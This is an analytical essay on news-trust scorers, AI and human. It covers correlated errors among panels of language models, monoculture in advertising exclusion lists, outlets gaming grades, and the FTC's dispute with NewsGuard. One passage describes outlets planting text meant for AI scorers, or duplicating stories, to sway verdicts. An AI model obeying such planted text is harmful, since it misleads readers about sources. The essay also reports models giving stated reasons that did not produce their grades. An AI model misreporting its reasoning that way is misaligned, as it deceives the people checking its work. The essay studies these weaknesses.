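When many people defer to one scorer, its mistakes affect the same outlets for all of them. Suppose each of 100,000 readers wrongly rejects a random 35 percent of accurate outlets. Each accurate outlet then loses about 35 percent of these readers. If the readers all follow a scorer that wrongly rejects 15 percent of accurate outlets instead, the average reader makes fewer mistakes, but the rejected outlets lose all 100,000 readers while the other accurate outlets lose none.

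The contrast is less sharp in practice because readers' mistakes overlap too. Most people distrust outlets they haven't heard of, for example. An advantage of a shared scorer is that correcting a mistake once corrects it for everybody. But someone has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when no other grade contradicts it.

### Five scorers that share mistakes

Using several scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. Correlated error is the tendency of different scorers to be wrong about the same items. Suppose five scorers label outlets reliable or unreliable, each is wrong 20 percent of the time, and readers follow the majority. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three scorers are wrong is:

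10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8 percent

If the five scorers always agree, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, and four of them add no information. If they share one verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is wrong 12.9 percent of the time, halfway between the rates for full agreement and full independence.

| How the five scorers judge | Majority wrong | All five wrong | Chance that a unanimous verdict is right |
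| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 5.8% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| One shared verdict in half of cases | 12.9% | 10% | 85% |
| Identically | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Five matching verdicts look like near-certainty. In the middle case they are only slightly better evidence than a single scorer's word.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for two judges with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ:

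chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the middle case, ρ is 0.5, so any two scorers are both wrong 12 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent if they were independent. Statisticians also convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is 1.7 for these five scorers.

Accuracy can still matter more than independence. One scorer that is wrong 5 percent of the time does better than a majority vote of five independent scorers that are each wrong 20 percent of the time.

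### How alike the models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33 percent is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

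A panel of models therefore provides much less independent checking than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, rather than the expected 99.99 percent.

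Newer models do no better on this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two AI answers. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. A mixed panel of six leading models and five small open-weight ones was equivalent to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, because the small models were much less accurate.

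The closest evidence to news comes from *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), which gave several models identical evidence on 300 real-world claims. A Qwen model and a Gemma model, from different companies, were both wrong about 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. The Qwen model overlapped less with a smaller Qwen model. Those two were both wrong about 88 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 65. Much of the overlap between the two larger models probably arose because both often declined to decide. Neither confirmed a true report that two named men went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The Qwen model's stated reason was that the evidence described the case without naming the men.

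Scorers can also share errors because they apply the same rules to their models' work. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four systems searched company filings for certain loan conditions. In 220 cases where all four found nothing, other models read the full filings and found something in 16. The misses came from rules that all four systems shared, such as those for selecting passages. News scorers that use the same criteria or the same search engine could fail together in this way, even if they run on different models.

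Models even make similar judgments about which sentences matter most. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that people highlighted in 120 web documents with those that models ranked as most important. Out of 14 sentences chosen in a typical document, two readers had about 4 in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had nearly 9. Sentence position and length explain part of this, and the gap between models and readers shrinks by about half when the models' choices go through the same random sampling as the readers'. But newer models agree with each other more than older ones do. A scorer makes a similar judgment when it decides whether an article left out something important, so a second model's assessment may add little to the first's.

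### Telling shared knowledge from shared error

High agreement alone doesn't show that scorers share errors. Two scorers that are each right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will agree on 90.5 percent of verdicts because both are usually right. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only questions that both models got wrong.

Judges may also share errors because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human judgements of each item disagreed. The panel's accuracy was 22 points lower than independent judges would have achieved, and difficulty explained only 7 percent of that shortfall, or 13.5 percent with a finer measure.

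Expert ratings offer a rough test of why models agree about news outlets. If we control for the expert ratings in Yang and Menczer's audit, the correlation between models falls only from 0.79 to about 0.72. Some of the remaining agreement could reflect knowledge that the experts lack, but some is plainly error, such as the models' shared mistake about the Lyme disease foundation.

Gorbett and colleagues propose a check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "unemployment rose in May" and "unemployment did not rise in May". If two scorers each accept both claims, they must have made the same error. The check gives only a minimum for shared error, because it misses cases where both scorers accept the false claim and reject the true one, which look like agreement on the truth. When the researchers corrected for the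 models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers.

### The same outlets rejected everywhere

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure one of its risks by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if failures were independent. The same ratio can be calculated for news outlets. Suppose three AI products each wrongly exclude 10 percent of accurate outlets. If their errors are independent, all three exclude the same accurate outlet in 1 case out of 1,000. If they use the same scorer, all three exclude the same 100 out of 1,000, so the ratio is 100. Separate audits of the products would find a 10 percent error rate in both cases.

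In experiments with census and credit data, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people than models trained on separate samples, even though overall accuracy was nearly identical. Building systems on the same large model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on a common model overlapped less in their failures than classifiers trained from scratch. Two news scorers that both run on GPT may therefore reject different outlets, depending partly on how their makers adapt the model.

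Scoring with different models may not protect an outlet either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the choices had been random and independent. Some of those rejections may have been correct because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

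Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns to hire one candidate each. Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, errors included. With an independent ranking, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh. Under certain conditions, both firms would be better off using their own less accurate rankings.

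This result doesn't apply directly to news, because two search engines can cite the same good newspaper, while two firms can't hire the same person. A more accurate shared scorer can therefore improve both search engines. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the market it models. But independent assessments are valuable in news, as in hiring, because a reader who consults a second AI product gains little if it excludes the same outlets as the first.

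### Outlets that change to suit the grade

Once a grade affects an outlet's audience or income, the outlet has a reason to change whatever the scorer measures. NewsGuard's *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022) reports that 2,141 sites, a quarter of those the company had rated, changed their practices after hearing from its analysts. By the time of its February 2026 lawsuit, NewsGuard had rated about 4,350 more websites but still put the number at more than 2,000, so either the changes had slowed or the company was using an old figure.

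Some of these changes are real improvements. A US site for medical professionals began publishing corrections, and a French news site separated opinion from news. Other changes are mostly cosmetic. A French health site met the standard for responsible reporting after it added a note to its homeopathy stories saying the science was unproven, and a US investment site told readers that all its coverage contained some opinion. NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill said publishers had "'gamed' our system, but this is a feature, not a bug", because the company wants them to know their scores and raise them.

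Brill is right when the change itself gives readers information they need, such as the name of an outlet's owner. His argument is weaker when a criterion serves mainly as a sign of accurate reporting. If 90 percent of accurate outlets and 30 percent of inaccurate ones disclose their owners, disclosure triples the odds that an outlet is accurate. Once 80 percent of inaccurate outlets disclose their owners, disclosure raises those odds by only an eighth.

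A site can raise its NewsGuard score without changing any of its stories. A site that loses 40 points for false content and irresponsible reporting and 25 for missing disclosures scores 35. If it adds all the disclosures, its score rises to 60, which puts it in the "Credible with Exceptions" band. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, a new ownership disclosure or corrections policy is grounds for an immediate review.

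Nobody outside the company has established how many changes were of each kind. NewsGuard's announcement of the first 500 improved sites, *More Than 500 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2019), mentions corrections policies, ownership details and staff contact information. Nieman Lab said those sites had "tweaked their online presence". The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, quotes Brill as saying the share of sites with perfect scores rose from about 15 percent to one in five because sites improved their practices.

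Slides by independent researchers, titled *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness*, report that published ratings rarely change and that average scores fell because NewsGuard added new low-rated sites. This is compatible with NewsGuard's count, because analysts contact publishers before they publish a rating. One left-leaning newsletter gained 25 points that way, which a comparison of published scores would not show. The resulting journal article, by Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, warns against reducing the scores to "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". Outlets that adapt to the scorer are another reason for that warning, since a few points for disclosure can move a site from one category to the other.

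Outlets have different things to change when the scorer is an AI. If a model penalises emotional language, the easiest response is to have another model rewrite every article in the tone of a news agency. This raises the grades of false stories without correcting them. Accurate articles also become less informative if writers replace "police killed two protesters" with "two protesters died" to avoid a penalty, because the new wording omits that police killed them.

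An outlet could also manipulate what a model reads, for instance by adding text meant for software rather than people or by spreading copies of a story across many sites, and models are vulnerable to both. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models often favored a repeated claim over one from a more credible source. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a model that rejected a claim about veganism because an unrelated passage in its evidence mentioned a "prank website". Nobody had planted that passage, and a larger model ignored it, but someone could supply such text on purpose to discredit a true report.

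### When old grades shape new ones

Published grades can influence later scorers, which then appear to confirm them. An AI scorer may, for example, read a grade on the outlet's own website. The Economist tells prospective subscribers that it meets all nine of NewsGuard's standards, and Wick Communications, a US newspaper company, displays its 100-point rating on local sites. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which an earlier score in a model's input pulled the model's score towards it, even when the model was instructed to disregard it. A scorer that reads a page displaying a grade may therefore partly repeat NewsGuard's grade, or one that a dishonest site has invented.

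The other route is training data. In *Brand-as-Memory*, a model's built-in credibility ranking of eight news brands correlated at 0.88 with Media Bias/Fact Check's factual ratings. With only eight brands, the margin of error is wide, from 0.26 to 1, and the ranking and the ratings may both reflect the brands' existing reputations. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found stronger evidence of copying in models that named rating services in their explanations. How far one mistaken grade spreads through later models still has to be inferred.

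Suppose an outlet deserves 80 out of 100, but the first scorer gives it 40. Each later scorer correctly judges the articles to be worth 80, but publishes the average of 80 and the mean of all earlier grades. The second scorer then gives 60, the third 65 and the fourth 67.5. All four grades make the outlet look mediocre, although three of the scorers judged its articles correctly. The error fades slowly as long as scorers keep reading the articles, but scorers that grade from memory alone would repeat the 40 indefinitely.

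New outlets are especially vulnerable because they have few other grades or articles to offset a low first grade. That grade can also reduce how many people read, cite and write about the outlet, which leaves later models with less evidence that the grade was wrong. An outlet with no grade can end up in the same position if every scorer treats "unknown" as "unreliable".

True reports that contradict common belief face a similar problem. Kim and colleagues point out that a model used as a judge can't reward a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. If scorers learned the same mistaken belief from the same sources, they will all mark the correction as false. AI judges also tend to reject too many claims. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, found that its AI judge rejected as unsupported some claims that experts considered valid, though the experts agreed only moderately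 with each other.

GPT-5.4 rejected a third of true claims in the PolitiFact test. If five scorers each had that error rate and their errors were independent, they would unanimously reject only 0.4 percent of true claims. If they shared a single verdict in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, they would unanimously reject 17 percent.

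## Gatekeeping power over who is read, cited and paid

An outlet that several scorers wrongly reject can lose readers and income even if hardly anyone sees its grades. Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide which sources people see, AI systems cite and advertisers pay. The argument that scorers hold this power has three premises:

1. Grades determine how many people an outlet reaches or how much it earns.
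2. Many advertisers, platforms and AI companies rely on the same few scorers.
3. Outlets can't opt out of being graded, and can't appeal to anyone except the scorer.

If all three are true, a few scorers can influence what the public learns. This would be true even if the grades were not politically biased, because an unbiased scorer also makes mistakes, and the outlets would bear the consequences.

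### Advertising exclusion lists

Grades are most clearly linked to income in advertising. When someone opens a web page, software auctions its advertising space. Advertising agencies, which run most large campaigns, can give that software an exclusion list of publishers whose space it should not buy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition law. Its *Complaint* (2026) against three large agencies says such lists may draw on the work of companies that rate news publishers. A publisher on an agency's list gets no bids from that agency and may never learn why.

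Advertisers have good reasons to want these lists. NewsGuard reported that in 2019 the insurer Geico was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a site controlled by the Kremlin. NewsGuard and the analytics company Comscore estimated that advertisers were accidentally spending $2.6 billion a year on untrustworthy sites in 2021.

Agencies did use the grades. The FTC's complaint quotes messages from early 2022 in which the agency group IPG told its rivals it was using NewsGuard to avoid "anything that scores red". Publicis, another group, said its clients could use a "global exclusion list" to exclude the misinformation sites NewsGuard identified. It is much less clear how much money outlets lost. The complaint alleges "dramatic declines" in advertising sales at conservative publishers but gives no figures and no comparison with other publishers.

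A simple auction shows why the loss would vary between outlets. Suppose each bidder's offer for a thousand views is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest offer. With n bidders, the average price is:

$10 × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

The table shows what happens if half the bidders put the outlet on their exclusion lists.

| Bidders before and after | Average price before | Average price after | Loss |
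| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, then 10 | $9.05 | $8.18 | 10% |
| 10, then 5 | $8.18 | $6.67 | 19% |
| 4, then 2 | $6.00 | $3.33 | 44% |

An outlet that many advertisers want loses little income when some of them leave, because others take their place. A small outlet with four bidders loses almost half its income per view. Both could lose more if the advertisers who use exclusion lists are big brands that usually bid the most.

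Advertisers also have little reason to check whether a list is fair. A campaign that runs on 44,000 websites loses almost nothing by skipping one accurate site, but an advertisement beside a hoax can embarrass the brand. If that embarrassment does 1,000 times as much harm as an advertisement on a good site does good, the brand should avoid any site with more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. This policy is sensible for the brand, but it excludes nearly every outlet the brand doesn't know. A company that sells scores to such advertisers has more to lose from passing one bad site than from failing several good ones.

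### Grades inside AI products

Grades appear to have more effect when companies apply them where readers can't see them. NewsGuard's visible shields did not detectably change the news people read on average, whereas DuckDuckGo halved clicks on Russian state sites by moving them down its results. An AI product can leave a source out altogether.

NewsGuard's chatbot, launched in June 2026, answers only from about 12,000 publishers that the company has approved. A publisher outside that group can't appear in an answer, even if it is the only one to report a true story. But the company is open about this restriction, so users can know about it before they start, and they can ask the same question elsewhere.

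General chatbots are harder to assess. NewsGuard licenses its ratings to AI companies, which could use them to remove low-rated sites from search results, rank them lower or select training data. A company could also pay for the ratings and hardly use them. Neither the user nor the publisher can tell from an answer whether a rating kept a source out. A licence therefore shows that a scorer could influence an AI product, but doesn't prove that it does.

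AI search seems to narrow the range of sources regardless of trust grades. Aral, Li and Zuo found that it showed fewer little-known sources, less variety and more low-credibility sources than traditional search. The search companies' own methods of selecting pages are a more likely cause than strict use of trust grades, which should have reduced the number of low-credibility sources. These companies have gatekeeping power whether or not they buy trust grades, and a better grade might do little for a small outlet that their software rarely selects.

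### Competition between scorers

NewsGuard, the scorer that critics most often accuse of dominating the market, is a small company. It told the FTC that it had less than 0.1 percent of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites. In its complaint, the FTC also describes NewsGuard and similar groups as "relatively small".

A scorer's market share is a poor measure of its influence, though. If an agency that spends $10 billion a year on advertising pays $1 million for an exclusion list, the scorer earns one ten-thousandth of the spending that its list affects. Concentration among its customers matters more. According to the FTC, the Big Six advertising groups accounted for $81 billion of the $155 billion in US media billings in 2023, or 52 percent. A small scorer could cut an outlet off from about half the market if all six used its list, but from very little if each made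 its own decisions.

Competition between scorers protects outlets only if the companies that buy grades choose different scorers and those scorers make different mistakes. AI scorers often make the same mistakes, as the experiments with panels of models showed. Scorers also compete for the companies that buy grades rather than for the outlets they grade, so an outlet that gets 40 from one scorer and 80 from another can't make an advertiser use the second.

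A related objection is that nobody forces customers to follow a grade. Advertisers may refuse to fund a site for any reason, and readers may ignore it. This is a good reply to the charge that scorers coerce customers, but it is less convincing as a reply to worries about public knowledge, because a wrong exclusion harms the outlet and its would-be readers, neither of whom made the choice.

Customers may also never have deliberately chosen the list they use. If 10 percent of advertisers would ask for an exclusion list, but 90 percent would leave it on if their agency had already applied it, the agency's default means nine times as many advertisers use the list. In that case, most of the gatekeeping power belongs to the agency, even though the scorer wrote the list.

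### No exit and no outside appeal

Outlets can't opt out of being graded, and a rating service that let them would be useless, because the worst sites would leave first. Some services let publishers respond. NewsGuard, for example, prints relevant comments from publishers alongside its explanation of their rating. But the company that gave the grade also judges the publisher's reply, and many AI scorers give publishers no way to reply.

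Courts offer little help to outlets that dislike their grade. Consortium News, a left-leaning website with low ratings, sued NewsGuard in 2023 for defamation and alleged violations of the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the US government. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025. NewsGuard says the court held that its ratings of the site were protected editorial opinion and compared the rating system to a newspaper's editorial section.

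Scorers can cite that decision to show that they may publish harsh grades, but not to show that the grades lack influence. A legally protected opinion can still be powerful. The law protects newspaper editorials, for example, even though their writers hope to change how people vote.

The FTC has argued that some grades are not journalism. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a British non-profit, licensed a list of websites that it considered likely to publish disinformation. GDI refused to give the FTC certain records, arguing in part that journalists have a right to protect them. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025), the FTC replied that licensing the list to paying clients under private agreements was commercial activity, not public journalism.

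Secrecy is a better reason than payment alone for treating private lists differently from published ratings, since newspapers also charge their readers. A publisher can answer a published rating that comes with reasons, but not a private list it has never seen. NewsGuard does both kinds of business. It explains its ratings to subscribers and also supplies them to advertisers who apply them where no reader will notice.

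### Owners and paying users

The people who own or pay for a scorer can influence who gets graded and how. In March 2025 Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, introduced AI-generated political labels and opposing arguments on the newspaper's opinion pieces. Within days the newspaper removed the AI's notes on a column about the Ku Klux Klan because they seemed to play down the Klan's racism. The columnists worked for Soon-Shiong and hadn't asked for the labels.

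A newspaper owner can use an AI grading system to make readers more sceptical of particular writers without changing their columns. The Los Angeles Times is a clear example of an owner's control over such a system, but its labels gave him little new gatekeeping power. They covered only the newspaper's own articles, whose publication he already controlled, and readers who disliked the labels had plenty of other newspapers to choose from.

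Objection is a service whose users pay to have AI judge a piece of journalism, so they decide which articles it examines. This can produce an unfair record even if the AI treats every article alike. For example, two newspapers might be equally accurate, but one investigates wealthy companies and the other mostly covers sport. Companies might pay for reviews of 100 of the first newspaper's articles, while someone pays for reviews of 4 of the second's. If all these articles are accurate and the AI wrongly faults 15 percent of accurate articles, the investigative newspaper would get about 15 adverse verdicts and the other probably one or none.

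Anyone who counted the verdicts would conclude that the investigative newspaper was much less reliable. Dividing by the number of reviews would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't correct for the fact that some people can afford to challenge stories about themselves and others can't. An AI scorer that found the verdicts on the web could make the same error in its grades.

### How the FTC's dispute with NewsGuard began

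The argument about gatekeeping power became a legal dispute when the US government accused NewsGuard of helping to deprive conservative media of advertising. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that the company had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent outlets. President Trump made him chairman in January 2025. NewsGuard points out that in an interview that April he said regulators could investigate companies and cost them a lot of money, and that "the path of least resistance is: 'Do what we say'."

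On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. In 31 sections, the agency asked for all documents about the ratings since the company's founding in 2018, along with reporters' notes, financial reports and customers' names. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson describes an investigation into whether any person or company, not only NewsGuard, had competed unfairly, for example through boycotts or other collusion.

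NewsGuard handed over more than 40,000 pages over the next eight months. It refused some requests, including those for its customers' identities, because it feared officials would pressure the customers too.

Meanwhile the FTC was reviewing the advertising group Omnicom's plan to buy another group, IPG, which would create the world's largest advertising agency. In June 2025 the FTC proposed to allow the merger on condition that the new company did not direct advertisers' money according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. The conservative broadcaster Newsmax, which has a low NewsGuard rating, complained that this wording would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard.

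The final order, in September 2025, also covered judgements about whether news reports are true and whether publishers follow journalistic standards. NewsGuard argues that the new wording fits its business exactly, and that only Newsmax and groups it funds submitted public comments in favour of such a change. After the order, a long-standing client told NewsGuard that it would not renew its contract because "recent developments" required more caution.

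### The lawsuit and both sides' arguments

In January 2026 NewsGuard formally asked the FTC to cancel the demand. On 6 February it sued the agency in Washington with the help of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group. It argued that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for protected speech, and that the demand was so broad that it also violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. As evidence of retaliation, it cited Ferguson's statements, the breadth of the demand and the change to the Omnicom order. NewsGuard denies that its ratings are biased against conservatives, but says the government could not punish it for them even if they were.

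The FTC replied that it was investigating collusion, not opinions. Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the agency accused NewsGuard of misrepresenting Ferguson's remarks and said the company could not show retaliation. The FTC's lawyer said at a hearing early in the year that the agency had sent 16 other demands in the same investigation (Courthouse News, *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*).

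This is evidence in the FTC's favor, because an investigation with 17 targets looks less like a vendetta against one of them. But Judge Dabney Friedrich asked whether the other demands were as "incredibly broad" as those sent to NewsGuard and to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog. The lawyer declined to discuss several nonpublic demands and could confirm only that the NewsGuard and Media Matters demands were similar.

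NewsGuard's lawyer had more difficulty with the question of harm. To stop the FTC while the case continued, the company had to show that waiting for a final judgment would cause damage that no later ruling could repair. The lawyer cited lost customers, legal costs and NewsGuard's decision to stop publishing certain reports on misinformation in the United States and cover only foreign misinformation.

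In March the FTC refused to cancel the demand. Ferguson wrote the decision himself, although his statements were the main evidence of retaliation. The court was therefore the first independent body to consider NewsGuard's complaint, though Ferguson's role doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

### The case against the advertising agencies

On 15 April 2026 the FTC and eight states sued three more of the Big Six (Dentsu, WPP and Publicis) and settled with them at the same time. NewsGuard was not a defendant. The FTC said in its announcement that collusion between agencies had "distorted America's modern public square".

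According to the FTC's complaint, the Big Six advertising agencies set up a joint body in 2018 to agree on a standard, the Brand Safety Floor, for which content no advertiser should fund. From 2019 they also worked through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an advertising industry group that added "misinformation" to the standard in June 2022. The FTC says that without the agreement, competing agencies would have offered advertisers different standards, some cheaper or better targeted, and that the agreement also reduced conservative publishers' revenue.

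The evidence that the agencies coordinated is fairly strong because much of it is in their own words. A vice president of their trade association said publicly in 2018 that on safety "media agencies have to put competition aside". The complaint also says that GARM's leader proposed a broader definition of misinformation with the conservative site Breitbart in mind.

The evidence against the ratings is weaker. Agencies can agree that advertisers should avoid misinformation without agreeing on which outlets publish it, and the complaint doesn't show that all six agencies used NewsGuard's grades. *FTC*, a MediaPost article on the settlements, quotes NewsGuard as saying that it doesn't work with the three agencies. The 2022 message from Publicis suggests that the agency once used the ratings, but this is consistent with NewsGuard's statement if the arrangement had ended by 2026. No court tested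 the allegations at trial.

The terms of the settlements matter more for scorers than the allegations. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) sets these main rules for WPP's media-buying business in the United States.

| Practice | Under the order |
| --- | --- |
| Agreeing with a rival agency not to buy from a publisher because of its news or political commentary | Forbidden |
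| Choosing publishers by the agency's own judgement of whether their news is true, or by another organisation's journalistic standards | Forbidden |
| Using a list of publishers that an advertiser expressly asked for | Allowed |
| Offering that advertiser's list to another client, if it is based on such judgements | Forbidden |
| Avoiding fraudulent content | Allowed |

WPP did not admit wrongdoing. The order lasts ten years and also requires WPP to appoint a monitor and tell the FTC how often each publisher appears on exclusion lists that clients requested for political reasons. It doesn't require WPP to tell the publishers.

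A ban on agreements between agencies would follow directly from the FTC's theory of collusion, but the order also stops WPP from deciding on its own to prefer publishers with good journalistic standards. If the problem was that agencies didn't compete on their standards, forbidding each of them to offer this kind of standard leaves them with less to compete on. The FTC could reply that six agencies might otherwise adopt the same list again and claim that each had chosen it independently. That is a reasonable concern, but a rule against sharing lists and plans would address it with less harm to advertisers who want help choosing publishers.

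The order preserves the free choice that one objection to the gatekeeping argument relies on, since any advertiser can still ask WPP to use NewsGuard's ratings. But the default has changed, and if defaults are as influential as in the earlier example, a scorer could lose most of its reach without any advertiser deciding against it.

Havas, the last of the Big Six without such an order, settled later on similar terms. The FTC says a federal court has approved the agreement.

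### The withdrawn demand and the appeal

On 16 April 2026, the day after the settlements, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records. It told the court that the new orders had resolved the issues behind the demand. NewsGuard replied that the settlements made its position worse, because three more agencies could no longer use its ratings unless an advertiser explicitly requested them.

The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that Friedrich refused the temporary injunction the day after NewsGuard filed this reply. According to a NewsGuard lawyer, Friedrich said the company had not shown irreparable harm. She did not find that the FTC had acted lawfully, and NewsGuard may ask for an injunction again, but it appealed immediately instead.

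MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026) reports that NewsGuard argued in June that the FTC's investigation was designed to restrict the company's speech by imposing a financial burden, and had succeeded. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* describes the October appeal hearing, at which the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the kind of harm the investigation and the merger settlement had caused. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

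Media Matters had more success against a similar demand. In August 2025 another judge in the same court blocked the demand and called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October an appeals panel refused to suspend that decision. The FTC also withdrew this demand in April 2026. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Media Matters dropped its lawsuit in May after the agency promised never to send it a substantially similar demand.

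Friedrich refused the injunction over the question of harm, so the difference between the two results doesn't show that NewsGuard's claim of retaliation is weaker. The withdrawal also solved less of NewsGuard's problem. Media Matters mainly wanted to keep its records private, whereas NewsGuard sells ratings to advertisers and still faces restrictions on the agencies that place most of their ads.

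### Pressure on a scorer and through it

Ferguson accused NewsGuard of using "the chokepoint of the advertising industry" for political ends. The FTC then acted against NewsGuard through the same industry, with orders binding advertising agencies that handled 52 percent of US media billings in 2023. NewsGuard says its own share of the market for advertising safety tools is below 0.1 percent. Even if the FTC is right about the agencies, the government now has far more say over how they use trust grades than NewsGuard ever had.

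The dispute was also expensive for NewsGuard, a small company. It said in its written complaint that its legal costs came close to 30 percent of its revenue from advertising safety services. Its lawyer told the judge that it had spent more than 30 percent of its total revenue, a much larger sum. The written figure is probably more reliable, and it is still high enough to make another scorer hesitate to fail an outlet with powerful allies.

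NewsGuard's lawyer said the demand had also affected its rating system, but his concrete example was the reports on domestic misinformation. Losing those reports matters if they were accurate, but readers would find it much harder to notice if a scorer quietly raised a grade from 55 to 65 to avoid trouble. An AI product that relied on the grade would then start treating the outlet as trustworthy, even though no one at the AI company had decided that it should.

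Relying on one scorer makes this kind of pressure more effective. Suppose 20 AI products each keep their own list of excluded outlets, and an official presses all 20 companies to restore a favoured outlet. If each company independently has a 30 percent chance of giving in, six will do so on average, and the chance that ten or more do is below 5 percent. If all 20 products use a list from one scorer with the same chance of giving in, the average is still six, but there is a 30 percent chance that the outlet returns to all 20 at once.

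In this example the shared scorer is no easier to intimidate than the companies. It might be harder, since a well-known organisation can attract free-speech lawyers and press coverage that a small AI company would not get. If the scorer had a 10 percent chance of giving in, the average product would be changed less often than it would be with separate lists. But the official would still need only one success to change every product, and could try again with each new investigation.

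Governments can also press AI companies directly. In July 2026 the FTC issued a draft statement on the accuracy of AI systems. A regulator that enforces accuracy in news answers has to decide which disputed reports are accurate, or rely on someone else's judgement. In its orders to the advertising agencies, the FTC treated judgements about the truth of news reporting as political viewpoints. If it took the same view of AI products, a company that excluded a source for publishing false stories could be accused of excluding it because of the source's politics.

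## Ways to make grades open to challenge

A trust grade is open to challenge if readers can see the reasons for it, the outlet or author can answer it, and another scorer can publish a different one. A private exclusion list meets none of these conditions. NewsGuard's published ratings do better because the company lists its criteria, explains its marks and asks publishers for comment before giving them a failing mark. But an objection achieves little if nobody has to act on it, so it also matters who decides whether a grade changes.

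### Reasons and replies

Published reasons and a right of reply work best for correcting plain mistakes. Suppose an analyst marks down a local newspaper for having no corrections policy, but the policy is on a page the analyst missed. The editor can point to the page before the rating comes out. Disagreements about judgement are harder to settle this way, because the analyst still makes the final decision when the editor disagrees that a story is misleading.

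A language model can easily generate reasons for every grade it gives, but those reasons may not be what produced the grade. Suppose a model gives an article 40 out of 100, and the stated reason is that the article names no sources. The publisher adds three named sources and the score stays at 40. When someone removes the publisher's name, the score rises to 70. The stated reason was plausible, but the publisher's name had lowered the score, so adding sources didn't help. This could well happen in practice, given how strongly outlet names influenced the models that Khan and colleagues tested.

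When an AI model assigns the grade, the right to rerun it is more useful than the right to an explanation. If the scorer publishes the model's version, its instructions and the pages it used, a publisher can change one thing at a time and see how the score changes, which isn't possible with a human analyst. But a dishonest site can use the same access to rewrite a false story until it passes. The scorer could reduce this risk by allowing only an independent auditor to run the tests for publishers.

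Many AI verdicts give readers no specific source to check. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected requests from early 2026 in which users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to verify a post. Only 30 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10 percent offered no evidence.

### Agreement across political divides

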